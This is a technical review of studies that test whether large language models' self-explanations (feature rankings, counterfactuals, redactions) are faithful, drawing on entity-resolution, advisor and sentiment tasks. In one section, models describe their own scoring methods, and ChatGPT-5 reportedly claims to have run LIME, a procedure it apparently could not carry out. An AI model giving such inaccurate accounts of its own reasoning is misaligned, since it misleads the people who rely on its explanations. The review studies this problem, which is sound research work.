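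The instruction shifted the justifications towards language and style, but topical reasons did not disappear. The model may have relied more on how students write, or it may have used the same evidence while less of it appeared in the justifications. When Harbison and Goel masked topical and demographic words in the introductions, the link between the predicted labels and the students' questionnaire results weakened, so topics seem to have contributed to the labels. The audit of the justifications covers one trait, one model and one annotator, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other tasks.

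In their pilot tests, dropping the request for explanations from the language-focused prompt made no visible difference to performance, unlike in the code reviews of Jin and Chen. Forcing the output into a strict schema weakened the link between the labels and the questionnaire results, and the researchers stopped using the schema. An output format that a developer chooses only for convenience can therefore change what the model decides.

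### Three prompt types on ten datasets

Teofili and colleagues compared the three prompt types on entity resolution, the task in the camera example. They tested Claude-4.6-Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets with a total of 9,568 test pairs. Seven are established benchmarks that cover beers, restaurants, cameras, watches and other shop products. The other three are synthetic, and two of them describe fictional books and car parts, which the models can't have seen in training. The third, FakER, is a stress test with 105 text fields per record, compared with three to eight in the other datasets.

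The model returned a "yes" or "no", a score for every feature and a counterfactual in a single call. The zero-shot prompt described the task and the two kinds of explanation, the few-shot prompt added the ten worked pairs, and the chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to reason first. The results are averages over five runs at temperature 0.

The table gives the agreement between prompts, averaged over the ten datasets and measured by Kendall's tau for the field rankings and cosine similarity for the counterfactuals.

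| Model | Measure | Zero-shot and chain-of-thought | Zero-shot and few-shot | Chain-of-thought and few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | Tau | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tau | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Tau | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Cosine | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Cosine | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

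If there are no ties, a tau of 0.63 means that two rankings put about 80% of feature pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.29 means about 65%, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. So the rankings are related, but a user who switches prompts should expect a noticeably different order, especially with Llama or Claude. Teofili and colleagues observed very similar results when the models scored single words.

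The effect of a prompt type depends on the model. With Llama, the few-shot and chain-of-thought rankings agree fairly well with each other but differ from the zero-shot rankings. With Claude, the rankings from all three types differ from one another to about the same degree. ChatGPT-5 has the most even results and the highest overall agreement, possibly because it can reason before answering any of the prompts. Its temperature may not have been 0, since users can't set it for GPT-5.

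A model can answer accurately and still give explanations that change with the prompt. On the camera dataset, ChatGPT-5 and Claude answer almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. But tau between prompts is 0.76 to 0.81 for ChatGPT-5 and only 0.37 to 0.48 for Claude.

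The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a dataset of Walmart and Amazon products, Llama's chain-of-thought rankings have a tau of 0.78 with its few-shot rankings but 0.13 with its zero-shot rankings. On FakER, tau never exceeds 0.24 for any model or pair of prompts. FakER has so many fields that most of them probably matter very little, and their order may be close to arbitrary. Tau gives a swap among those fields the same weight as a swap at the top of the ranking.

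### Different answers and repeated runs

Part of the disagreement between explanations could come from cases where two prompts led to different answers. Teofili and colleagues compare explanations over all record pairs and don't mention excluding these cases. They report F1 for each model but not for each prompt, so their results don't show how often the answers differed. The answers could have differed often for Llama, whose F1 is only 0.62 on cameras and 0.59 on watches.

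The restaurant dataset offers a partial check, because all three models have an F1 of 1 there. If that score holds under every prompt, the answers were all correct and therefore all the same. The explanations still disagreed:

| Model | Zero-shot and chain-of-thought | Zero-shot and few-shot | Chain-of-thought and few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
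| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Agreement is mostly a little higher here than the ten-dataset average, but it is lower for Claude's zero-shot and chain-of-thought rankings. Different answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. This is only one dataset, with 189 test pairs, and restaurants seem to be an easy case for all three models.

Rerun noise is harder to rule out, because the study does not report how well repeated runs of the same prompt agree on individual records. Some of the gap between a tau of 0.37 and perfect agreement may therefore come from this noise rather than the prompt. But rerun noise alone can't easily explain Llama's results. The few-shot and chain-of-thought rankings would be unlikely to agree at a tau of 0.66 if both were very noisy, so the low values for pairs that include the zero-shot prompt reflect either a real effect of that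 prompt or unusually noisy zero-shot rankings.

The counterfactual similarities look better than the rankings, but the two are measured on different scales. Cosine similarity can also stay high when the edits are different. In the example of the invented cameras, it was 0.8 with plain word counts. Compared with that, Claude's averages of 0.56 to 0.58 suggest substantial differences between prompts. The comparison is rough because the study weighted words by their rarity, which can lower the similarity of texts that differ in their rare words.

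### Fields, words and counterfactuals under the same prompt

The prompt also determines whether the model scores whole fields or single words. Teofili and colleagues checked whether the two kinds of scores give the same ranking of fields. They averaged the word scores in each field, ranked the fields by these averages, and compared this ranking with the one from the model's field scores.

The two rankings had almost nothing in common. The study reports average tau values between 0.02 and 0.09 for its nine combinations of model and prompt. These don't match its results for individual datasets, which give averages of 0.07 to 0.15 when recalculated. Either way, tau is close to zero and far lower than it is between prompt types. For someone who wants to know which field mattered, the choice between field scores and word scores may affect the answer more than the choice between zero-shot and few-shot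 prompts.

The averaging probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose the field scores are 0.9 for the model name and 0.5 for the price. In a second call, the same language model scores single words in listing A and gives "Solva" 0.1, "50" 0.9 and "$640" 0.6. The model name now averages 0.5, below the price, even though "50" has the highest score of any word in the listing. If each field took its highest word score instead, the model name would still rank above the price. Averaging would lower the score even more for a long description with one decisive word.

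Counterfactuals were somewhat more consistent between the two levels, with average similarities from 0.24 to 0.60. The chain-of-thought prompt produced the highest similarity for ChatGPT-5 (0.60) and Claude (0.50) but the lowest for Llama (0.24), so no prompt type gave the most consistent counterfactuals for every model.

The study also compared each attribution with the counterfactual the model wrote in the same reply. The table shows the attribution share and the top-k overlap for whole fields.

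| Model, as labelled in the chart | Measure | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | Attribution share | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attribution share | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Attribution share | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Top-k overlap | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Top-k overlap | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Top-k overlap | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

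The paper's chart and text conflict over which model has the best match between attribution and counterfactual. In the chart it is ChatGPT-5, but according to the text it is Claude, whose match improves with worked examples. The two models' labels may have been swapped in the chart, since switching them would make the numbers largely fit the text. This is a guess, and nothing in the paper shows which version is right.

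The results for Llama do not depend on that question. Its zero-shot counterfactuals almost never edited a field that its own attribution ranked in the top k. With so few fields in each record, random edits would hit a top-ranked field more than 1% of the time, so badly formed output may be part of the cause. With ten worked examples, the overlap rose to 0.45. Each example paired an attribution with a counterfactual, and Llama may have learned from them how the two should fit together. That would make its explanations more coherent without necessarily changing how it decides.

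In the row labelled ChatGPT-5, the edited fields account for more than 70% of the attribution score, but only about a third of them are in the top k. This suggests that the counterfactuals often edit several fields at once, including unimportant ones. For single words, the match is poor for every model and prompt, with an attribution share of at most 0.25 and a top-k overlap of at most 0.05.

### How the models described their own method

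The models explained their scoring in a follow-up that appears in the study's preprint but not in the published version. After each model had given its answer and explanations, Teofili and colleagues asked it two more questions in the same conversation: what procedure it had used to assign the scores, described as precisely as a formula, and what strategy it had used for the counterfactual. Each model gave 20 replies, 10 about the fictional books and 10 about the fictional car parts.

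Claude's rule of thumb gives a field a positive score if the records disagree on it and a negative score if they agree. The size of the score depends on how well that kind of field usually tells items apart. To build the counterfactual, Claude said it would take the highest-scoring field, make the smallest edit and stop as soon as the answer flips. It added that it had not run the full LIME algorithm.

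ChatGPT-5 usually gave the method's formulas to support its claim that it had run LIME. For the counterfactual, it described a single edit to an important field, such as a book's title or a part's number. Llama's replies ranged from citing the similarity of word vectors to giving every field a default score of zero. Some of its counterfactual descriptions contained wrong field values or changed both records.

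A description of this kind is useful because it can be tested. If Claude followed the rule it described, its counterfactuals for non-matching records should start with a top-ranked field, and the top-k overlap should be high. Claude's measured overlap is between 0.14 and 0.36, or between 0.32 and 0.37 if the chart's labels are swapped, and neither range fits the rule well. The test is imperfect because the averages cover all ten datasets and include matching records, which may have no disagreeing fields for the rule to apply to. Any negative scores for fields that agree would also distort the attribution share, because they cancel positive scores in its sums.

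Even a description that fit the scores perfectly would not prove that the model had followed it. The scores were already in the conversation when the model described its method, so it could have devised a rule to fit them. Llama's changing descriptions also do not prove that its scores came from a different process each time, because it may have described one process in many ways. The replies can rule out only methods that the model could not have carried out, such as LIME.

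Teofili and colleagues go further and call the models' inability to carry out a proper procedure a root cause of unreliable explanations. The models' replies are not strong enough evidence for this, because the prompts deliberately left the method open and never required a particular procedure. A test of the claim would tell a model which method to use, let it query itself through a tool, and check whether its explanations improved.

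## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they test a self-explanation indirectly. They work out how the model should behave if the explanation is right, then change the input and see what the model answers. If the camera's model name matters most for the invented cameras, changing it should affect the answer more often than changing the brand.

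A faithfulness test has to use the same prompt that produced the explanation, including the request to explain, because the prompting strategy and the request can both affect the model's answer. A zero-shot ranking might describe the zero-shot decision well and still fail a test that uses a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Removing the top-ranked features

Teofili and colleagues test an attribution by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model gets at matching records:

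1. Sort the features of every record pair by their scores in the self-explanation.
2. Remove the top 10% from each pair and have the model answer again.
3. Compute F1 over the whole dataset.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
5. Plot F1 against the share removed and take the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better, because F1 should collapse early if the ranking puts the most influential features first. Here are two invented rankings for a large set of camera pairs, with straight lines drawn between the points:

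| Share of features removed | 10% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a good ranking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
| F1 with a poor ranking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

If removal had no effect and F1 stayed at 1, the area would be 0.8. The poor ranking's area is only half of that because any model does badly once most of the record is gone, so it helps to compute the area for a random ranking too. For short records, the result also depends on rounding, since 10% of five fields is half a field.

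Another problem with this test is that F1 measures correctness, but an explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. If the price led the model to a wrong "no", a faithful explanation ranks price first. Removing the price may then change the answer to a correct "yes", which raises F1 and makes the explanation look less faithful. Counting how often the answer changes would avoid this problem.

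### Necessity and sufficiency

Pawar and colleagues count changed answers, and they score each feature separately. The necessity score, PN, is how often the answer changes when one feature changes and the rest stays. The sufficiency score, PS, is how often the answer stays the same when that feature stays and the other changeable features are removed:

PN(f) = (1/n) × sum over trials of 1[M(x₋f) ≠ y]

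PS(f) = (1/n) × sum over trials of 1[M(x₊f) = y]

M is the model and y is its original answer. The input x₋f has only feature f changed, while x₊f keeps f and removes the others. The expression 1[...] counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't, and n is the number of valid replies out of three trials. The study applies both formulas to two tasks with synthetic inputs:

| | Advisor task | Risk task |
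|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 client profiles with 18 fields each | 100 prompts, each an ordinary request plus three or four risky passages |
| Decision | Which of 13 advisors suits the client | A risk score from 1 to 5 |
| Edit for necessity | Give one field its most different valid value | Delete one risky passage |
| Edit for sufficiency | Mark the other 17 fields as unknown | Delete the other risky passages |
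| Always kept | The list of advisors | The ordinary request |

In the advisor task, the most different value of an ordered field such as income comes from the opposite end of its scale, so a priority of 3 out of 10 becomes 8. In the risk task, moves from 4 to 3 and from 5 to 1 count equally as changed answers, so the scores measure how often a feature affects the answer, but not how much.

For the invented cameras, the edit has to make the listings agree, because making them differ even more could hardly turn a "no" into a "yes". The researcher replaces "Solva 70" with "Solva 50" in listing B, leaves the other fields alone and runs the model ten times. It answers "yes" nine times and "no" once, so the necessity score of the model name is 9/10, or 0.9. The same procedure gives the other fields their scores:

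| Field | Answer changes in ten reruns | Necessity score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 9 | 0.9 |
| Resolution | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sensor | 2 | 0.2 |
| Price | 1 | 0.1 |
| Brand | 0 | 0.0 |

Ten reruns give only a rough estimate. Nine changes in ten reruns are compatible with a true rate from about 0.55 to almost 1, and six changes with a rate from about 0.26 to 0.88, so even the order of the top two fields is uncertain.

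We can now compare the scores with the three self-explanations. For simplicity, we assume the scores are the same under all three prompts, although in practice each prompt would need its own reruns.

| Prompt | Top three, with necessity scores | Mean | Spearman's correlation of order and scores | Strongest field left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Model name 0.9, brand 0.0, price 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | Resolution, 0.6 |
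| Few-shot | Model name 0.9, sensor 0.2, price 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 | Resolution, 0.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | Model name 0.9, sensor 0.2, resolution 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.5 | Price, 0.1 |

Three fields picked at random would have a mean of 0.36 on average, so the zero-shot list does slightly worse than chance even though it starts with the right field. The chain-of-thought list contains the three strongest fields, so it has the highest possible mean.

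The few-shot list has its three fields in the right order but leaves out resolution, the second most influential field. Pawar and colleagues check for both ordering errors and omissions. They correlate the stated order with the scores, and they compare the highest-scoring feature that the model did not cite with the lowest-scoring one that it did. The second check is hard to pass in the advisor task because it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three. Each score is based on only three trials, so noise alone will sometimes make an uncited feature appear more influential than a cited one.

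Necessity and sufficiency can differ for the same field. If two fields are each enough for a "no", changing one leaves the other in place, so both may have a necessity of zero and a sufficiency of one. Sufficiency can be misleading if a model answers "no" whenever it has too little information, because every field would then look sufficient. The only way to detect this is to run the model with all five fields missing.

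The study prompted the models to consider both criteria but give a single ranking. In the advisor task, the two criteria ranked the cited features quite differently, with average correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. One ranking can't match both orders well, so part of the measured error comes from asking for only one.

### Counterfactuals that should flip the answer

A counterfactual explanation contains its own test. The researcher makes the proposed edit, runs the model again and checks whether the answer flips. Teofili and colleagues call the share of counterfactuals that succeed validity:

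validity = counterfactuals that flip the answer / all counterfactuals tested

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the check with a hiring decision. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When they asked for a small edit that would lead to a "yes", it changed the candidate's degree from biology to computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a new chat and the model answered "yes", so the explanation passed. The test needs a new chat because the user's request for a "yes" could itself have led to that answer in the old one.

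A bad explanation can easily pass this check. If the counterfactual for the cameras copies all of listing A into listing B, the answer will surely become "yes", but this doesn't show which field mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between validity and minimality, and finds that by default models write counterfactuals that are valid only in this trivial sense. A high flip rate is therefore uninformative unless the edits are also small. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports that models also often fail the check, giving answers that do not match their own counterfactuals.

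Even a short counterfactual can include a change that has no effect on the answer. Editing both the model name and the brand would usually flip the invented "no", but judging by the necessity scores, the change to the model name probably causes the flip. Undoing the edits one at a time would show this, though it would require a few more calls.

### Redacting the words that matter

To test attributions in running text, Madsen and colleagues replace the words the model listed with a redaction marker, then ask for the classification again in a new session. The prompt explains the marker and allows "unknown" as an answer. If the model listed all the words it needs, it should no longer be able to classify the text, so the explanation passes when the model can't determine the sentiment.

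In a second version, the model writes the redacted text itself. It could pass the test by redacting everything, but Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach for attributions, redactions and counterfactuals.

Huang and colleagues had found that ChatGPT resisted labelling a review as positive or negative when information was missing, which made the usual measurements of confidence unworkable. Madsen and colleagues therefore let the model answer "unknown", and an explanation passes if the model gives that answer after the words it lists are removed. The test is demanding because one remaining clue can be enough for the model to classify the text. An explanation may list the three most influential words and still fail because of a fourth.

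The tests include only cases that the model classified correctly, because a wrong label could let a counterfactual pass without any edit. For example, if the model has called a positive review negative and the prompt asks for a negative version, the unchanged review already meets the request. Excluding such cases is sensible, but it means the results don't cover wrong answers, which are often the ones users most want explained.

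### Comparing what feeds the answer and the explanation

The tests so far check what an explanation claims. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compare how the model uses its input when it answers with how it uses the same input when it explains. They call their measure CC-SHAP. It works in four steps:

1. Use SHAP to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer.
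2. Divide each contribution by the sum of their absolute values, because the raw values depend on how probable the output is, which can differ between the answer and the explanation.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the size of each input token's share.
4. Compare the two sets of shares.

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance(shares for the answer, shares for the explanation)

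The result is the cosine similarity of the two sets and lies between −1 and 1. In the invented example, with whole fields in place of tokens, the shares might be these:

| Field | Share in the answer | Share in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Resolution | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Sensor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Price | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Brand | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The cosine is 0.70. It isn't higher mainly because resolution feeds only the answer and brand feeds only the explanation.

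CC-SHAP gives a graded result and works for explanations given before or after the answer, but it takes about four minutes per example and needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also doesn't assess the text of the explanation directly, an objection that Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath raise against attribution tests of this kind in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*. A model could draw on the same tokens for its answer and its explanation and still write something false about them.

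### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. This property is called simulatability, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use other language models as the predictors. A predictor sees the original input, the first model's answer and a related input. It guesses the first model's answer to the related input, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

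normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

If the related inputs are too similar to the original, the predictor can guess well by repeating the first answer, and if they are too different, it needs information that the explanation could not contain. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Their 7,000 pairs come from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and they used five models as predictors.

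Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, and all had a positive average gain, between 11% and 37%. But any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it, so they replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with self-explanations, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage looks real but small. For Qwen 3, a family of open models, the gain was 34.2% with self-explanations and 31.2% with explanations from other families, so roughly nine-tenths of it required no self-knowledge.

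Inconsistent answers limit how well anyone can predict a model. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a gain of 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other. The measured gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only a small part of the shortfall.

Averages can hide misleading explanations. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess.

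Nguyen and colleagues have the model under test write the related inputs itself. The model is given its own explanation and generates other inputs that the explanation would fit. If the explanation for the cameras is that one maker sells two different models, the language model writes new pairs of that kind. It then answers them, and the explanation counts as sufficient if the answers match the original. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the same explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the explanation fully determines the output. A sufficiency score therefore depends on the inputs chosen, including the fixed list of advisors in the study by Pawar and colleagues. Letting the model choose the inputs should favour it, yet its explanations still fell short of sufficiency.

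### Faithfulness or consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that no existing test, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other and do not examine the process inside the model. A model could use separate mechanisms to answer and to explain, and its answer and explanation could still happen to be consistent. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

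"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" supports its argument by comparing earlier tests with CC-SHAP on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on two tests of its written reasoning and 0% on three others. Its answers mostly stayed the same after the tests' edits, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure.

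The disagreement between tests is a good reason not to report a single test score as "faithfulness". The tests still have value because they measure different things. One checks whether an explanation mentions a hint that swayed the answer, and another checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second without contradiction.

The strength of the deeper objection depends on whether an explanation describes the language model's process or its behaviour. "I compared the model names first and then the sensors" describes a process, which editing the listings cannot confirm. "The model name influenced the answer most" can be read as a claim about behaviour, which editing the listings tests directly. Pawar and colleagues claim only results about behaviour and say that their scores do not recover the language model's internal computations.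 This seems a sufficient reply to the objection for rankings and counterfactuals.

A related dispute is whether passing or failing a check is more informative. If consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, a failure should tell us more than a pass. Madsen and colleagues say the opposite, that negative results are less informative than positive ones. Both can be right, because Parcalabescu and Frank assess a particular explanation, while Madsen and colleagues assess what the model can do. A failed check counts against the explanation tested but leaves open whether another prompt would have produced a better one.

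### What else can change the answer

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise more practical objections in an opinion paper on self-explanations. They consider tests based on edited inputs unsuitable for language models, partly because the edits can be unnatural or the model can still answer from background knowledge. Another reason is that answers vary with small changes in wording and from run to run.

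**Unnatural inputs.** A text full of gaps may confuse the model or make it refuse to answer, and then the change in behaviour has little to do with the missing feature. Madsen and colleagues reply that their results were similar when the model wrote the redacted text itself, which should make the text less foreign to it. This is only partly convincing, since both versions contain the same odd markers. Pawar and colleagues avoid gaps in the advisor task by substituting valid values. They also tried marking fields as unknown, on two Claude models, and compared the necessity scores of the first, second and third cited features:

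| Edit | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most different valid value | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| Marked as unknown | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |

The order of the scores holds when the kind of edit changes, but their values shift, so scores from different kinds of edits are not comparable. Edits can also combine individually valid feature values into an odd profile, such as a very young client with a retiree's finances. Mayne and colleagues use real records, which are less likely to have this problem, but two features may differ at once, making it harder to tell which one changed the answer.

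CC-SHAP has the same problem, because SHAP works by masking parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank nonetheless present CC-SHAP as a measure that needs no input edits.

A model may be able to answer from background knowledge, without the evidence in the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can still predict the same sentiment after every word that conveys it is removed. Similarly, deleting the resolution from a famous camera's listing is a weak test if the model learned the resolution in training. Replacing it with a different value is a stronger test, because the listing then conflicts with what the model learned. Using fictional products, as in two of the datasets of Teofili and colleagues, largely removes the problem.

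Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if the answer stays the same after the words an explanation cites are removed, this can itself be evidence against the explanation. But a correct explanation can also fail this test if the remaining words are enough to produce the same answer. For example, the language model may have used the model name, as its explanation said, but would still have answered "no" from the resolution alone.

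Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so when editing a feature changes the answer, the feature's meaning may not be the cause. Prompt sensitivity is probably the most serious of these objections because it can make any feature look influential.

As a control in the risk task, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another from the same category. For the feature that the models had cited first, the score still changed in about 31% of trials, compared with about 71% when the replacement came from a different category. In the advisor task, moving a value to its nearest neighbour changed the answer in 41% of trials, and moving it to the most different value changed the answer in 57%.

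Subtracting the smaller figure and treating the rest as the true effect would overcorrect, because a neighbouring income bracket is a real difference and a reworded threat may be milder than the original. Still, the control shows that a necessity score of 0.3 on its own may mean very little. It covered only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model can also answer the same input differently on a rerun. Running the unedited input several times shows how often this happens. If the model answers "yes" to the original camera listings once in ten runs, a score of 0.1 for price is no evidence that price matters.

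### What a behavioural test still establishes

With these controls, a necessity test supports a limited causal claim about roughly how often one kind of edit to one field changes the model's answer under one prompt. This claim doesn't depend on what happens inside the model or on whether the explanation is sincere or well written.

In the invented shop, the zero-shot explanation ranked brand second, which suggested that the person who maintains the catalogue should spend a week standardising brand names. Ten reruns with matching brands would have produced ten more "no" answers. The true rate of "yes" answers could still be as high as about 0.3, and one pair of listings can't represent a whole catalogue. But running the same test on a few dozen pairs would take minutes and could spare the maintainer a week of unnecessary work.

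## Which prompts give more faithful explanations

Few-shot prompts have given the most faithful explanations so far, but the evidence comes mainly from one study, and the advantage varies between models. Teofili and colleagues ran the removal test on the rankings from all three prompt types, using the same three models and ten datasets as in their comparison of agreement. The table gives the average area under the F1 curve, where lower is better.

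| Model | Scores for | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | Whole fields | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole fields | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Whole fields | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Single words | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single words | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Single words | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

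For whole fields, few-shot prompts have the lowest average area with every model. They beat zero-shot prompts on all ten datasets with ChatGPT-5, on nine with Llama and on seven with Claude. The size of the gain varies by dataset, and over 40% of ChatGPT-5's improvement comes from the fictional books alone, where the area falls from 0.43 to 0.06. On the real camera listings, ChatGPT-5's area falls from 0.18 to 0.13, while Claude's rises from 0.18 to 0.19. The few-shot averages are still well above the 0.03 to 0.09 that post-hoc methods reach on the same data.

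The evidence on chain-of-thought prompts is contradictory. Teofili and colleagues write that these prompts gave significantly more faithful field rankings than zero-shot prompts for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, but their published averages are slightly worse with chain-of-thought for both models. Llama's average is worse only because of the restaurant dataset, where the area was 0.90 with chain-of-thought and 0.10 with zero-shot prompts (lower is better). Without that dataset, Llama averages 0.25 with chain-of-thought and 0.31 with zero-shot prompts. The 0.90 looks like an error, because even if the curve starts at 0% removed, an area that large would require perfect matching after 90% of each record had gone. A misprint for 0.09 would make Llama's results fit the text, but that is a guess. No such outlier explains the conflict for ChatGPT-5, whose chain-of-thought rankings were better on five datasets,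 worse on four and level on one.

### How firm the few-shot advantage is

Teofili and colleagues compared the prompts with paired t-tests, which use the differences on each dataset to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. The clearest result was that few-shot prompts beat zero-shot prompts for ChatGPT-5 (p < 0.001). That p-value may overstate the evidence, because the same test on the ten published pairs of field-level areas gives p ≈ 0.03 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

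For Claude, only two of twelve comparisons were significant. Both favoured few-shot over zero-shot prompts, one for word rankings and the other for field counterfactuals. The few-shot advantage over chain-of-thought prompts was significant only for ChatGPT-5's field-level explanations. With only ten datasets, a real difference of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance, so the prompt may still affect how faithful Claude's explanations are.

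For single words, most differences between prompts were not significant. Llama's average fell from 0.29 to 0.20 with a few-shot prompt, but about two-thirds of that drop came from two of the ten datasets.

A smaller area also doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. Suppose the ten worked pairs in a few-shot prompt contain only complete records. The model may then perform poorly on records with gaps, and F1 would fall quickly whichever fields the researcher removed first. Researchers could test for this by running random rankings under each prompt. If the few-shot prompt lowered the area for random rankings too, part of its advantage would not come from the explanations. Teofili and colleagues report no such baseline.

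### Explanations of wrong answers

Teofili and colleagues also calculated faithfulness separately for correct and incorrect answers. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the two scores differed by at most 0.05 under every prompt. Claude's area was smaller for correct answers by 0.471 with a zero-shot prompt and 0.480 with a chain-of-thought prompt. With a few-shot prompt, the gap was 0.090.

At face value, the results suggest that Claude's zero-shot and chain-of-thought explanations are least reliable when people most need them. Teofili and colleagues suggest that the models may be rationalising their answers after the fact, and that hard cases may produce both a wrong answer and a less coherent ranking. They think the worked examples help anchor the explanation to the input.

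The measure itself could also produce a gap like this, because removing the field that caused a wrong answer can raise F1. In a group where every answer is wrong, F1 starts at zero and cannot fall, so some of Claude's apparently unfaithful explanations may have correctly identified the field that caused the error.

### Counterfactuals under the three prompt types

The study's counterfactual results also favour few-shot prompts, but some of them are doubtful. For whole fields, the published flip rates for ChatGPT-5 and Llama are identical on every dataset and under every prompt, 30 values in all. Two such different models would not match 30 times by chance, so one model's results have probably replaced the other's. Nothing in the paper shows which set is genuine.

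| Model | Edits to | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 (doubtful) | Whole fields | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (doubtful) | Whole fields | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Whole fields | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Single words | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single words | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | Single words | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

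In the four rows without this problem, few-shot prompts raise the flip rate by three to nine percentage points over zero-shot prompts. The study does not measure how much of each record the counterfactuals changed, so the extra flips may come from larger edits.

### Keeping the conversation or asking for reasons first

A second study does measure the size of the edits. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. Each model first gave an answer, then wrote a minimal edit that should reverse it, and finally classified the edited text. The prompts for the edit differed:

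- **New conversation:** the prompt states the earlier answer and asks for the edit.
- **Same conversation:** the request follows the original question and answer.
- **Reasons first:** the model lists the words that caused the answer, then may change only words from that list.

The table shows averages over 20 settings (ten models on two tasks), calculated from the published results. Closeness is one minus the ratio of the number of edits to the length of the longer text. The last row shows the share of edits that fall within passages human annotators marked as evidence for the correct label.

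| Measure | New conversation | Same conversation | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Closeness to the original | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Edits within human-marked evidence | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

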